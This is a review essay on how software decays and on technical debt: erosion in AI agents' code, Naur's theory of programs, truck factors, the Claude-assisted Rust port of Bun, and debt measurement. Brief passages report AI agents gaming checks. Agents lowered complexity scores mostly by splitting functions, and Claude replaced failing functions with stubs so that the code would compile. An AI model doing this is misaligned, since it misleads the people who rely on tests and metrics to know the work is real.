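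In the fault model, large and recent changes to a module were the best predictors of its future faults, and adding the module's size or complexity didn't improve the prediction. The researchers take this as evidence that changes cause faults. But the weight of a change in the model falls by more than half each year, to about 2 percent of its original value after five years. If the main harm were lasting damage to the structure, old changes should matter more than that. The pattern fits a simpler explanation at least as well: new code contains errors, and people gradually find them. The number of developers who had worked on a module also made no difference, although Parnas's account implies that code edited by many people should have more faults. Eick and colleagues suggest that strict programming standards may have hidden such an effect.

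They call their evidence mixed but persuasive on the whole, and concede that they found no dramatic, widespread decay. Developers could still add features to the system after fifteen years. A program too decayed for developers to add features would probably not have had such a long history to study.

### Coding agents that extend their own programs

Researchers can now run a version of this experiment in hours with AI coding agents, which are language models that write, run and edit code on their own. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later stages add other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections. The specification describes only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the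 design. At each new stage, the agent receives its earlier code but no record of the conversation that produced it. This puts the agent in much the same position as Parnas's later maintainer, who has the program without the concept behind it.

The researchers' measure of "structural erosion" differs from architectural erosion, since there is no intended architecture to compare the code with. It measures how far complexity has become concentrated in a few large functions. Each function has a mass,

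mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

and erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Take a program with one function of 100 lines and complexity 20, and ten functions of 16 lines and complexity 4. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 16 each, so erosion is 200/360, or 56 percent. If a programmer splits the large function into four equal parts, each has a complexity of 5 or 6, and erosion drops to zero even though the program contains exactly as many decisions as before.

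Erosion rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs. The average complexity of a program's most complex function grew from 27.5 to 69. In one run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had copied the same pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven command-line options and never moved the shared logic into a separate function.

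For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects with public histories. Average erosion was 34 percent in the latest versions and 68 percent across the agents' programs. Erosion rose by 2.6 percentage points per stage in the agents' programs, compared with a median of 0.5 points between sampled versions of the public projects. These growth rates are hard to compare because each stage adds a major feature to a program that is only a few stages old. Most of the public projects were already established, and a sampled version might contain only a small edit. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* avoids part of this problem by testing agents on 963 successive changes to six existing Python projects. It also found that agents added more complexity than human developers did, even when the agents' code passed the tests.

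Erosion rose in 53 percent of the 196 public projects with enough data, so by this measure, years of change did not reliably make human-written programs worse. Some maintainers presumably worked to prevent erosion, but the study didn't record whether they did.

It is also unclear how much erosion affects the next change. The dollars spent on the model per stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last. But erosion had a correlation of only 0.17 with the cost of the next stage, compared with 0.50 for the number of lines. Much of the rising cost may therefore come from the program's growth alone.

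Orlanski and colleagues tried to prevent erosion with better instructions. One prompt told agents to avoid very large functions, long chains of conditions and similar faults. It reduced average erosion from 49 to 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and from 64 to 42 percent for GPT-5.3 Codex. But erosion still rose from stage to stage, except with GPT-5.4. The agents started with cleaner code, but it then eroded at about the same rate as without the prompt.

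### Feedback after every edit

In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) instead gave agents measurements while they worked. After each turn in which an agent changed code, a tool listed every changed function whose complexity exceeded 6 and prompted the agent to bring it below that limit. A control group received the same general advice about clean code just as often, but no measurements. The researchers tested four models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems and on Commit0, in which agents rebuild 25 Python libraries from their specifications.

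| Model | SlopCodeBench: erosion with advice only | Change with complexity feedback | Commit0: erosion with advice only | Change with complexity feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.0% | −42.8 points | 25.1% | −12.3 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 53.0% | −52.9 points | 23.1% | −12.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.6% | −4.5 points | 12.2% | −7.0 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.6% | −69.2 points | 31.1% | −26.6 points |

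On SlopCodeBench, feedback eliminated almost all the remaining erosion and kept it at or below 2.2 percent at every stage, even though the agents started each stage without their earlier conversation. The repeated advice alone reduced erosion by 13 to 38 points compared with no messages, and for Haiku it accounted for most of the total reduction. A report that listed the lines the agent's tests did not run, but gave no complexity figures, made erosion worse for three of the four models. Agents evidently improved what the report measured, which is a reason to check whether they made the code simpler or only lowered the score.

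To find out, Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function called from only one place were still part of its caller. For the three models other than Haiku, only 8 to 18 percent of the improvement on SlopCodeBench remained. Most of the reduction had come from splitting large functions, as in the example with four equal parts. Splitting can still help a reader. The researchers examined the 20 largest reductions in the DeepSeek and GLM runs, and they judged that 17 had divided the code into named concepts that could be tested separately. The total number of branches on SlopCodeBench also fell by 14 to 21 percent for the same three models, so the agents did remove some complexity. On Commit0, however, the number of branches hardly changed for DeepSeek and GLM.

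Splitting a function does not change how its parts interact. A programmer could lower the highest complexity count by moving each exception in the shop's pricing function into its own small function, but the price would still depend on whether a coupon was applied before or after the minimum.

Complexity feedback also did little to reduce erosion in old code. In a third set of tasks, agents updated existing projects to their next release. Average erosion in these projects started at 33 percent, and the feedback lowered it by 0.3 to 1.1 points relative to the control group. The effect was clear for only two of the four models. The tool reported only functions that the agent had just changed, so it left out most of the existing code.

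Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help as programs grow, but they found no detectable gain in correctness and did not test whether the restructured programs took less effort to extend. To test this, they propose a new benchmark that would use long sequences of change requests and record how much effort each change takes in code written with and without feedback.

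## How a program's maintainers lose the knowledge behind it

Parnas wanted documentation precise enough for a stranger to work from. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur doubted that any documentation could be that good. He argued that the main result of programming is the knowledge programmers build up while they work, which he called a theory and ranked above both the code and the documents. If he is right, a program can start to decay when its programmers leave, even if nobody changes the code.

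### What the holders of the theory can do

According to Naur, someone who has the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the activity it supports and justify why it is the way it is. They can also judge how best to make a change, because they see how the new demand resembles things the program already does. For the shop's $20 minimum, the code contains only a comparison with the number 20, but such a programmer knows that the minimum exists because small parcels lose money. If the shop starts to sell downloads, she will see at once that the minimum shouldn't apply to them.

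Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. Group A had written one that worked very well. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly larger language on a different computer, and started from group A's. Group A gave them the annotated code, a long written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Group B then submitted its plans for the new features to group A. Several of the major ones ignored facilities the compiler already had and relied instead on patches that would have destroyed its power and simplicity. Group A spotted these cases instantly and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure.

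Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but many kinds of additions had made that structure entirely ineffective.

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A new team could revive it only by rebuilding the theory, which Naur calls "strictly impossible" from the documentation alone. He prefers to discard the code and let the new team solve the problem afresh, which he expects to cost no more.

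### What follows from Ryle and what needs evidence

Naur took his notion of a theory from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued that acting intelligently takes more than following rules. People can follow a rule well or badly, and if following it well required a second rule, that one would require a third, and so on without end. Naur adds that someone who can recite Newton's laws doesn't have Newton's theory until they can see that the laws apply to both pendulums and planets. He thinks no list of criteria can capture that kind of similarity.

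Even if Ryle is right that no document can replace the ability to judge a change, a programmer might still acquire that ability from documents. Physics students acquire Newton's theory although Newton is dead. They do have teachers, which Naur would stress, since he compares learning a program to learning a musical instrument under supervision. But a programmer alone with an old program can also practice, by running it, changing a line and seeing what breaks. Ryle's argument about rules can't settle whether such practice is enough, because that is an empirical question.

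Naur softens the claim almost immediately. He writes that revival is costly at best, and that the new team's theory may differ from the original and fail to match the code in places. The weaker claim is much easier to believe and less worrying, because a new team doesn't need the original theory, only one good enough to change the program without damaging it.

The compiler case partly supports this weaker claim. The documentation discussed at length the very facilities that group B overlooked, so the knowledge had been written down and group B missed it, perhaps because its members read in a hurry. Group A judged group B's plans and may have favored its own structure. Naur does not compare the ten years of decay with the history of a compiler that its original team maintained for as long, and he gives no figures for the cost of starting afresh.

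### Counting the people a project depends on

In 1994, someone on the mailing list for the programming language Python asked what would happen if its creator, Guido van Rossum, died. The questioner had just come from a meeting where the major objection to using Python was its dependence on van Rossum. Programmers now call the measure of this risk the truck factor, which is the smallest number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck, or leave for any other reason, to put a project in serious trouble.

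Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimate it from a project's change history. For every file, they give each developer a score:

score = 3.293 + 1.098F + 0.164D − 0.321 ln(1 + A)

F is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, D is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and A is the number of changes by everyone else. Developers count as authors of a file if they score at least 3.293 and more than 75 percent of the file's highest score. The algorithm then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, then the next, and stops when fewer than half the files have an author left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed. If one programmer is the sole author of 60 of the shop's 100 files, the shop's truck factor is one.

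Creating a file counts as much as nearly seven later changes. Suppose one programmer created the pricing file and changed it five times, and a colleague then changed it ten times, adding all the exceptions. The creator scores 4.44 and the colleague 4.36, although the creator may not have opened the file for years. Some developers whom Avelino and colleagues surveyed objected to this. One said that even the original author has to approach old code with "essentially fresh eyes".

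Of the 133 popular projects in that study, 65 percent had a truck factor of one or two. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) covered 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Of these, 57 percent had a truck factor of one and 25 percent a truck factor of two.

These numbers depend on which files are counted. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when its thousands of installation recipes were included and 2 when they were left out. The 2016 survey also asked developers whether losing the people it had identified would put their project in trouble. Among those who gave a clear answer, developers from 30 projects agreed at least partly, and developers from 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought others could take over. A low truck factor shows that few people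 wrote most of the code, which is only a proxy for how many understand it. The measure leaves out reviewers who have read every change but written none, and it counts someone who pastes in an AI-written file as the file's author.

### After the main developers leave

The 2019 study also followed projects that had lost all their main developers, those who make up the truck factor. It treated a developer as gone if their last commit (a recorded change) came at least a year before the project's latest. By this measure, 315 projects, or 16 percent, had lost all their main developers. Of these, 128 later gained one or more new main developers, usually one.

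In 41 percent of the recoveries (about 50 projects), all the new main developers made their first commit after the old ones had left. This counts against the strict version of Naur's claim, because people who had never contributed to these programs took them over. However, they may have had help from people who knew the code. Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 of the new main developers, including some who had contributed earlier, and when asked what had helped them, they most often mentioned friendly and active owners or members. About half got involved because they used the program themselves, so they already knew something about the activity it supported.

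The people surveyed complained most often about lack of time and difficulty getting access to the project's main repository. Few mentioned the code, but the survey covered only people who had succeeded, so it doesn't show that the code was easy to understand. It left out anyone who had opened the code of one of the other 187 projects, failed to make sense of it and given up.

Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, many of them much less popular. Almost 90 percent had lost all their main developers at least once, and only 27 percent of those recovered. Part of the difference from the 2019 study's 16 percent may come from how each study defines a loss. Under the 2019 rule, a project where everybody stops at the same time counts as having lost nobody, because the last developer's final commit is also the project's latest. Nourry and colleagues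 appear to count any developer who has been inactive for a year as lost, so their figure would include finished programs and abandoned hobby projects.

If lost knowledge were the main obstacle to recovery, projects with a longer history should be harder to take over. In the 2019 study, the projects that recovered were younger and had fewer commits than those that didn't, but in the 2024 study they were older and had more.

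Evidence on turnover and defects is thin. In a 2020 study of 174 open-source projects by Ferreira and others, cited by Nourry and colleagues, projects with higher turnover tended to fix bugs more slowly. Naur would expect this, but larger projects also had higher turnover, and they may have had more bugs waiting. Slower repair also doesn't mean that developers made more errors. In the telephone switch, the number of developers who had worked on a module didn't help to predict its faults.

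### Code that nobody on the team can explain

Truck factors are calculated on the assumption that whoever adds code understands it, at least at the time. That assumption is less safe when an AI writes the code. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) describes a student team in her entrepreneurship course whose progress stalled in week eight because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When she met with them, she found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

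Storey distinguishes cognitive debt from intent debt. Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system, and that understanding is close to Naur's theory, held by several people. Intent debt is a lack of written goals, constraints and reasons. The shop has intent debt if no document explains the $20 minimum, and cognitive debt if nobody on the team can explain it. Storey argues that AI may reduce messy code while making both debts worse. Programmers who write code, even badly, have to form some picture of how it works, but they can accept generated code without one. She also cites research by Shaw and Nave, who found that people who adopt AI output with little scrutiny become more confident even when the AI is wrong. A team like that might not notice that it had lost its understanding of the system until a change went badly.

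This mechanism is plausible, but Storey supports it only with an anecdote and an argument. Students in a hurry could have the same problem without AI, and she doesn't compare her team with one that wrote its code by hand. She also doesn't measure how well developers understand code that an AI wrote for them. A study could test this by having two groups build the same program, one with an AI assistant and one without, and asking both to predict the effects of a change before making it. Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?*, reviewed 104 sources, 73 of them blogs, industry reports and similar material. They too warn that developers may merge code whose logic they don't fully understand, and they found no standard benchmark for the resulting debt.

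Storey recommends that developers walk each other through code they did not write, and that they record the reasons for a decision when they make it, because reasons are hard to recover later. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype for guided paths through a program that link users' needs to design decisions, code and tests. People write the explanations, and AI helps find outdated stops.

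She also reports that some practitioners object that a team often doesn't need this understanding, just as managers have always had to trust their staff. But a manager can usually ask someone who understands the code. The objection is stronger if an AI model can take that person's place by working out what it needs from the code each time.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

A recent rewrite of a large program is a partial test of this. Jarred Sumner began writing Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, in 2021 in a language called Zig. Programmers using Zig have to manage memory by hand, and Bun kept having leaks and crashes that another language, Rust, can often prevent. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines in 11 days, for about $165,000 at the public price. He thinks three engineers who knew the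 code would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is not a neutral source.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and they had far more to go on than a new team reviving a program from its text alone. Sumner asked for a translation that kept Bun's architecture, so most design decisions were already made in the old code. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig or Rust, so the same tests could check both versions. On one Linux system they made nearly 1.4 million checks, and Sumner says that no test was skipped or deleted.

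The copies of Claude also had help from Sumner, who wrote the first version of Bun. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448, and monitored the work for most of the 11 days. When he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with stubs, which compile but don't do what the functions are supposed to do, so he changed the instructions to stop this. Group A had played much the same role for group B.

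So Bun never died in Naur's sense, and the port is little evidence of whether anyone can revive a dead program. The port also mostly avoided the decision that group B got wrong, which was how to fit a new feature into an old design. *Holding A Theory*, codepoetics's reply to Naur, argues that code carries part of its theory as traces, and that language models are extremely good at following these traces but tend to extend programs in odd ways. The port is consistent with the claim about traces but hardly tests the one about extending programs.

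The whole test suite had passed before Sumner merged the new code, but the tests covered only what somebody had thought to check, and he lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Some came from lines that look alike in the two languages but behave differently. In one case, a check also added a file to the list that Bun uses to reload pages during development. Zig runs such a check in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent is left out of release versions, so reloading sometimes failed there. Another regression occurred because Claude had left a temporary number in place of a limit. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which real projects exceeded.

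Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, provided some outside evidence that the new version works when it tested for a known memory leak. The old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version's peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. The test did not measure how hard Bun is to change.

Sumner says Bun's Rust code feels very similar to the old Zig code, and that anyone who understands the original will understand the translation. This is believable for him and his team, who already understood the original. A newcomer has to learn about 780,000 lines of Rust that no person wrote. Sumner also plans to restructure the code gradually into more typical Rust, which will make knowledge of the Zig version less useful. Development has continued, and a later release, Bun 1.4.1, fixed 202 issues and added support for a newer web protocol.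 But a list of fixes doesn't show how much work each one took, or whether the people who approved the fixes could have explained the code.

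## Technical debt: principal, interest and how they are measured

Technical debt is also mainly about how much work a change takes. Cunningham (1992) introduced the comparison with debt in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on a program that managed short-term investments for banks, pension funds and companies. He had to explain to his boss why the team kept rewriting code that already worked, and because they made financial software, he compared the rewriting to repaying a loan.

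### Shipping what one only partly understands

Cunningham's team started from a working prototype and kept extending it. Everyone on the team knew at least roughly how all of the code worked, and they had rewritten the mature parts many times, which he called consolidation. He compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite, but until then, "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest". If a team never consolidates, its programmers end up knowing only their own parts of the program, and the debt can bring an engineering organization to a standstill. He likened the traditional method of designing a program in full detail before writing any of it to paying everything up front.

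Many programmers took Cunningham's debt metaphor to mean that they could write bad code now and clean it up later. Cunningham rejected that reading in a 2009 video, saying he had never been in favor of writing code poorly. He used "debt" to mean the gap between the program and what its programmers have since learned. They ship code that expresses their current understanding as clearly as possible, even if that understanding is partial. They then learn from seeing the program in use, and repay the debt by changing the code until it looks as if they had known this all along. The code has to be clean from the start, or it will be too hard to refactor later.

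The 1992 report is less clear about this, since "not-quite-right code" could also describe careless work. But it calls consolidation the key to understanding the program, so the later explanation probably reflects at least part of the original meaning.

Each of the four exceptions in the shop's pricing function may have clearly expressed what the programmers knew when they wrote it. They later realize that discounts are steps in a sequence, but the four scattered conditions don't show that sequence as a table would. This gap between the code and the programmers' current understanding is debt in Cunningham's sense, even though nobody took a shortcut in writing the exceptions. The programmer who typed thirty charities into the code, however, knowingly took a shortcut.

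Fowler (2009), in *Technical Debt Quadrant*, argues that the debt metaphor is useful both for considered decisions and for messes made out of ignorance. The programmer Robert Martin had wanted to reserve the term for considered decisions. Fowler instead asks whether a team took on its debt deliberately or inadvertently, and whether it was prudent or reckless. A team that ships early after weighing the cost of a later repair has taken on deliberate, prudent debt, while one that has never heard of good design takes on reckless debt without noticing. Fowler considers inadvertent debt inevitable even for excellent teams, because it can take a year of work on a program to find out how they should have designed it.

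Some debt comes from outside the team. J. David Morgenthaler, then at Google, told a 2016 seminar that the company's underlying systems changed so fast that developers often had to choose between a stable platform that would soon lose support and a new one that was still incomplete. In his view, they took on debt either way and could choose only which kind.

### A definition and two kinds of principal

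That seminar, held at Dagstuhl, a center for computer science meetings in Germany, produced the definition that researchers now commonly use. *Managing Technical Debt in Software Engineering* (Avgeriou, Kruchten and colleagues, 2016) records that definition, in which technical debt consists of parts of a program's design or code that are "expedient in the short term" but can make later changes "more costly or impossible". It describes the debt as an actual or contingent liability that affects only internal qualities, mainly how easily programmers can maintain and extend the system.

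A contingent liability is a debt that someone must pay only if some event occurs, as when a person guarantees a friend's rent. For technical debt, the event is a change to the affected code. Because the definition covers only internal qualities, a missing feature is not technical debt. The participants included this limit because they saw a risk that people would call anything harmful a debt. They also excluded social debt, people debt and process debt from the definition, although these may cause technical debt. The list of debts has kept growing, and Ehsani and colleagues found sources on AI-assisted programming that add prompt, data, ethical and provenance debt.

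Avgeriou and colleagues distinguish the initial principal, which is the effort a shortcut saved, from the current principal, which is the effort a better solution would take now. Suppose the typed list of charities saved the programmer two days, which is the initial principal. Other parts of the shop's program have since come to rely on that list, so building a proper customer record would now take ten days, which is the current principal.

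They also distinguish two kinds of interest. Recurring interest is the continuing loss from slower work, more errors and lower quality. Accruing interest is the extra cost of new software that depends on the not-quite-right code. In the shop, the work of adding each charity by hand is recurring interest, and the extra cost of building a new invoicing system around the typed list is accruing interest.

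### When a repair pays for itself

Suppose a repair to the shop's pricing module takes 10 days. Leaving the shortcut in place adds half a day to each change, and programmers make 12 changes a year. The interest is therefore 6 days a year, and the repair saves as much time as it took after 20 changes, or 20 months. Over five years, it takes 10 days and saves 30. Days already lost to the shortcut are irrelevant to the decision because the repair can't recover them.

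The break-even point is very sensitive to how often the module changes:

| Changes per year | Interest per year | Time for a 10-day repair to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 days | 1 year 8 months |
| 4 | 2 days | 5 years |
| 1 | half a day | 20 years |

The code is equally bad in all three rows. Fowler likewise says that even a debt taken on knowingly may not be worth repaying if it is in a part of the program that people rarely change.

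The module's expected lifetime matters just as much. Suppose there is an even chance that the shop will buy a new pricing system and retire the module in a year, and that otherwise it will keep it for three. The shortcut will add either 6 or 18 days of work, or 12 on average, so the 10-day repair is only just worth doing. If the chance of early retirement is more than two in three, the average drops below 10 days and the repair is no longer worth doing.

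If the shop will settle its plans within three months, it does better to wait. If it decides to retire the module, the programmers leave the shortcut alone and lose 6 days over the year. If it decides to keep the module, they have lost 1.5 days by then and spend 10 on the repair, for a total of 11.5. With even odds, the two outcomes average 8.75 days, compared with 10 for repairing at once. A team that postpones a repair may therefore be acting sensibly, although from the outside this looks the same as neglect.

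These figures assume that the shortcut adds the same half day to every change. In a model on the blog Shape of Code, the extra work instead grows with the amount of code written since the last refactoring. A session of programming takes

C = B + kLˣ

where B is the time the session would take on freshly refactored code, L is the number of lines written since the last refactoring, and k and x are constants that someone has to estimate. Take x as 1, and suppose that each session's worth of new code adds an hour. The extra time is 1 hour in the first session, 2 in the second and 10 in the tenth, for a total of 55 hours. Refactoring after the fifth session reduces the total to 30 hours, so it is worth doing if it takes less than 25. If the work ends with the tenth session, refactoring after the ninth saves only 9 hours, and refactoring after the tenth saves nothing. Under these assumptions, Cunningham's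 advice to repay promptly is good advice for a program with a long future, and bad advice for one that is nearly finished.

AI coding agents may also make repairs faster, as the port of Bun suggests. If the 10-day repair took one day, it would save as much time as it took after two changes. But agents might also reduce the extra half day per change, and if both times fell by the same proportion, the break-even point would stay at 20 changes.

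### Where the comparison with a loan fails

Unlike people who borrow from a bank, programmers who take a shortcut usually don't know how much they owe, at what rate, or when the payments are due. They may not even know that they have taken on debt. Fowler admits that he can't think of a financial loan that a prudent person takes out inadvertently, which makes inadvertent technical debt hard to explain to managers.

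Unlike a loan, technical debt has no agreed principal. One programmer may estimate that a better customer record would take five days to build and another fifteen, and they may also disagree about what a better record would look like. The initial principal is just as hard to determine, because it depends on how long the proper solution would have taken, and the team never built it. It also leaves out much of the shortcut's benefit. If the two days saved on the charity discount allowed the shop to launch it before December, when charities place most of their orders, the shortcut may have been worth far more than two days of a programmer's time. Avgeriou and colleagues acknowledge that principal doesn't capture such opportunities, which may not come again.

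The interest is even less certain, because a programmer who takes three days to make a change rarely knows that it would have taken two and a half in better code. Unlike interest on a loan, it is also due only when somebody changes the code, so the owner can avoid it by leaving the module alone, and retiring the module cancels the debt. Technical debt in stable code is therefore less dangerous than the word "debt" suggests, but a change in plans can suddenly make a harmless shortcut a source of extra work. The list of charities, for example, causes no extra work until the shop decides to serve schools and hospitals as well.

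Technical debt often creates work for someone other than the person who took it on. A programmer who saved two days with a shortcut may have left by the time someone else has to spend ten days dealing with it.

### From rule violations to minutes

Managers still want a number, and static analysis tools provide one. These tools check code, without running it, against rules such as limits on the complexity of a function or the amount of duplicated code. Ehsani and colleagues report that one of them, SonarQube, is commonly used to find signs of debt in AI-written code. Its debt estimate is based on a method called SQALE, which assigns a repair time to each kind of violation. SonarQube adds up these times and divides the total by the estimated time needed to write the whole program from scratch, which gives the debt ratio.

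Suppose the shop's software has 10,000 lines, and the tool assumes that each line takes half an hour to write, or 5,000 hours in total. It finds 300 violations that take 5 minutes each to repair, 90 that take 20 minutes and 10 that take four hours. The repairs add up to 95 hours, so the debt ratio is 1.9 percent. If someone changes the assumed writing time to 15 minutes a line, the ratio doubles to 3.8 percent although the code is the same. If programmers add another 10,000 lines without violations, the original ratio falls by half although they haven't repaired anything. Average complexity misled researchers in the same way in some tests of Lehman's second law.

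The number of hours is more informative than the ratio, but it estimates only the current principal. A violation in a module that nobody has opened for six years adds as much to the total as one in a module that changes every week. To decide what to repair, a team would have to combine the tool's figures with a record of where changes occur and how long they take.

The tool can also price only the problems it detects. Avgeriou and colleagues report that in all the examples collected from industry, the most significant debt came from design trade-offs, which measures of code quality don't reveal. A tool can find a function with too many branches, but it can't determine that the charities belong in the customer record. Comparing the sketch with the code, as described earlier, can reveal twelve forbidden calls from the shop's web pages to its database, but only after an engineer has drawn the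 intended design. Francesca Arcelli Fontana and her colleagues tried five tools that compute a debt index. They told the Dagstuhl seminar that the tools often left out architecture and otherwise checked mainly for circular dependencies between parts of a program.

Debt measurements also depend on the tool. Another report from Dagstuhl notes that several commonly used tools give different results even for simple measures, such as a program's size and complexity, and that not every problem they find is technical debt. Ehsani and colleagues cite two comparisons of detection tools that found persistent disagreement about what counts as debt. A company that switches tools could therefore see its measured debt rise or fall even if its code has not changed.

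### Do violations make changes more expensive?

Even an arbitrary rule would be useful if code that broke it reliably took more work to change. Some evidence for this comes from large business systems, which companies often buy and then modify. The vendor sets standards for these modifications, and Ramasubbu and Kemerer (2016) counted those that broke the standards as technical debt. According to Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, systems with more of this debt had more bugs, longer repair times and slower delivery of new features. These are correlations, and a company with unusual needs may both break more standards and have a system that is harder to maintain. But vendor standards are a better starting point than general rules about tidy code, because they describe what the rest of the system relies on.

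Avgeriou and colleagues summarize a method that Forrest Shull of Carnegie Mellon University presented for testing rules one project at a time. A team first states a goal, such as lower maintenance costs, and a rule it expects to help, such as following a reference architecture. A tool then searches all past versions of the code for violations, and the team checks whether changes cost more where the rule was broken. If they didn't, the team refines the rule or drops it. Shull reported that no single set of rules consistently matched the important symptoms of debt across projects and goals. If that is right, one table of repair times for every project is unlikely to predict each project's interest well.

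Most researchers can't run this test because they lack data on effort. Avgeriou and colleagues point out that open-source projects generally don't record effort, although most of the relevant questions about debt depend on it. The telephone switch described earlier had effort figures for only 54 features. Experiments with AI agents have an advantage because the cost of every stage is known to the cent. SlopCodeBench found a weak link between erosion and the cost of the next stage. This is close to a direct measurement of interest, and it suggests that the interest was small, at least over programs with eight stages or fewer.

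Teams can also keep a list of debts by hand. Graziela Tonin, Alfredo Goldman and Carolyn Seaman asked 60 students, working in teams, to identify and track the debt in their projects. The teams checked their lists for known debt in any part of the program they were about to change, which is when the interest falls due. Most members said they refactored more often as a result, and some used the list to negotiate more time with their customer. These are the students' own reports, from short projects, and don't show whether later changes took less time. But a list like this can include the misplaced charities, which a static tool would miss.

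### Rework and review after Copilot

If interest is hard to measure in old code, researchers can instead measure how much correction new code needs when it arrives. This matters more as AI tools write more of the new code. Ehsani and colleagues cite an analysis of 211 million lines of code from 2020 to 2024 by GitClear, a company that sells software for measuring programmers' work. Duplication increased, and copied code outpaced refactored code for the first time. The timing suggests that AI tools contributed, but a trend over time can't separate their effect from that of other changes in those years.

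In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. It officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not others such as Java and C++. Xu and colleagues examined 2,755 open-source projects from July 2020 to July 2022. Microsoft owned the projects, and its employees were among the few people with access to the preview. The researchers compared the 1,660 projects written mainly in a supported language with the rest.

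The study uses a method called difference-in-differences. If corrections rose by 10 percent in projects with supported languages and by 7 percent in the others, the estimated effect of Copilot would be an increase of about 3 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without Copilot. The monthly figures from before the preview show no clear difference in trend, which supports that assumption but can't prove it.

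Contributors to these projects submit their changes as pull requests, which somebody must approve before they are added to the program. In projects with supported languages, the number of pull requests rose by 4.3 percent relative to the others, and lines added rose by 17.7 percent. Rework, meaning further commits to a pull request after its first submission, rose by 2.4 percent with the number of pull requests held constant. The effect was near zero in the first months and between 4 and 10 percent from the sixth month on, as one would expect if people adopted the tool gradually.

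Xu and colleagues interpret the additional rework as technical debt. The main objection is that the rework happens before anyone merges the code. If a reviewer notices the thirty typed charities and has the programmer build a customer record instead, the project has avoided a debt. More rework could mean worse submissions, but it could also mean stricter reviewers, who leave less debt behind. To tell these apart, one would have to measure how hard the merged code was to change.

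Pull requests also got longer. If lines rose by 17.7 percent and pull requests by 4.3 percent, the average pull request grew by roughly 13 percent, while its rework grew by only 2.4. Rework per line may therefore have fallen. (The calculation is rough, because the researchers estimated the two effects separately and on a logarithmic scale.)

The study's title concerns a second analysis, of 1,699 individual contributors. After the preview, the most active quarter of them made 19 percent fewer commits and reviewed 6.5 percent more pull requests. This group had averaged 166 reviews a year, so the increase is about one more a month. It is also statistically weak, with a p-value of 0.086, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The number of pull requests these contributors opened themselves rose by an estimated 7 percent or so, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. They may have bundled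 their work into fewer commits.

Part of the drop in commits could have happened without Copilot. The researchers ranked contributors by how many commits they made before the preview. People at the top have often had an unusually busy year and tend to do less in the next one, while people at the bottom tend to do more. Comparing top contributors in supported languages only with top contributors in other languages would remove this effect, but the published equation assumes that contributors of every rank would otherwise have followed the same monthly trend. From the least active quarter to the most active, the estimated changes are +44, +12, −4 and −19 percent, which is the pattern this effect would produce by itself.

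The researchers also did not know which contributors used Copilot, only which languages it supported. The estimates therefore average over users and non-users, and the effect on users could be considerably larger. In 2021, Copilot completed code that a person was already writing, whereas with agents that submit whole features, a reviewer may be the first person to read the code.

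## How long acknowledged shortcuts stay in the code

Developers sometimes admit a shortcut in a comment (a note in the code that the computer ignores), as the programmer did when she typed thirty charities into the shop's pricing code. Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. The comment records when a developer judged that the code needed more work, so researchers can check years later whether anyone did that work.

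### Finding the comments

Aniket Potdar and Emad Shihab began this line of research in 2014. According to *A Survey of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Sierra, Shihab and Kamei, 2019), the two read 101,762 comments from four large open-source projects and drew up 62 patterns that signal an admission, such as "hack", "fixme" and "probably a bug". Between 2.4 and 31 percent of files contained admitted debt, depending on the project. Experienced developers had introduced most of it, and tight deadlines made no difference, which the researchers had not expected.

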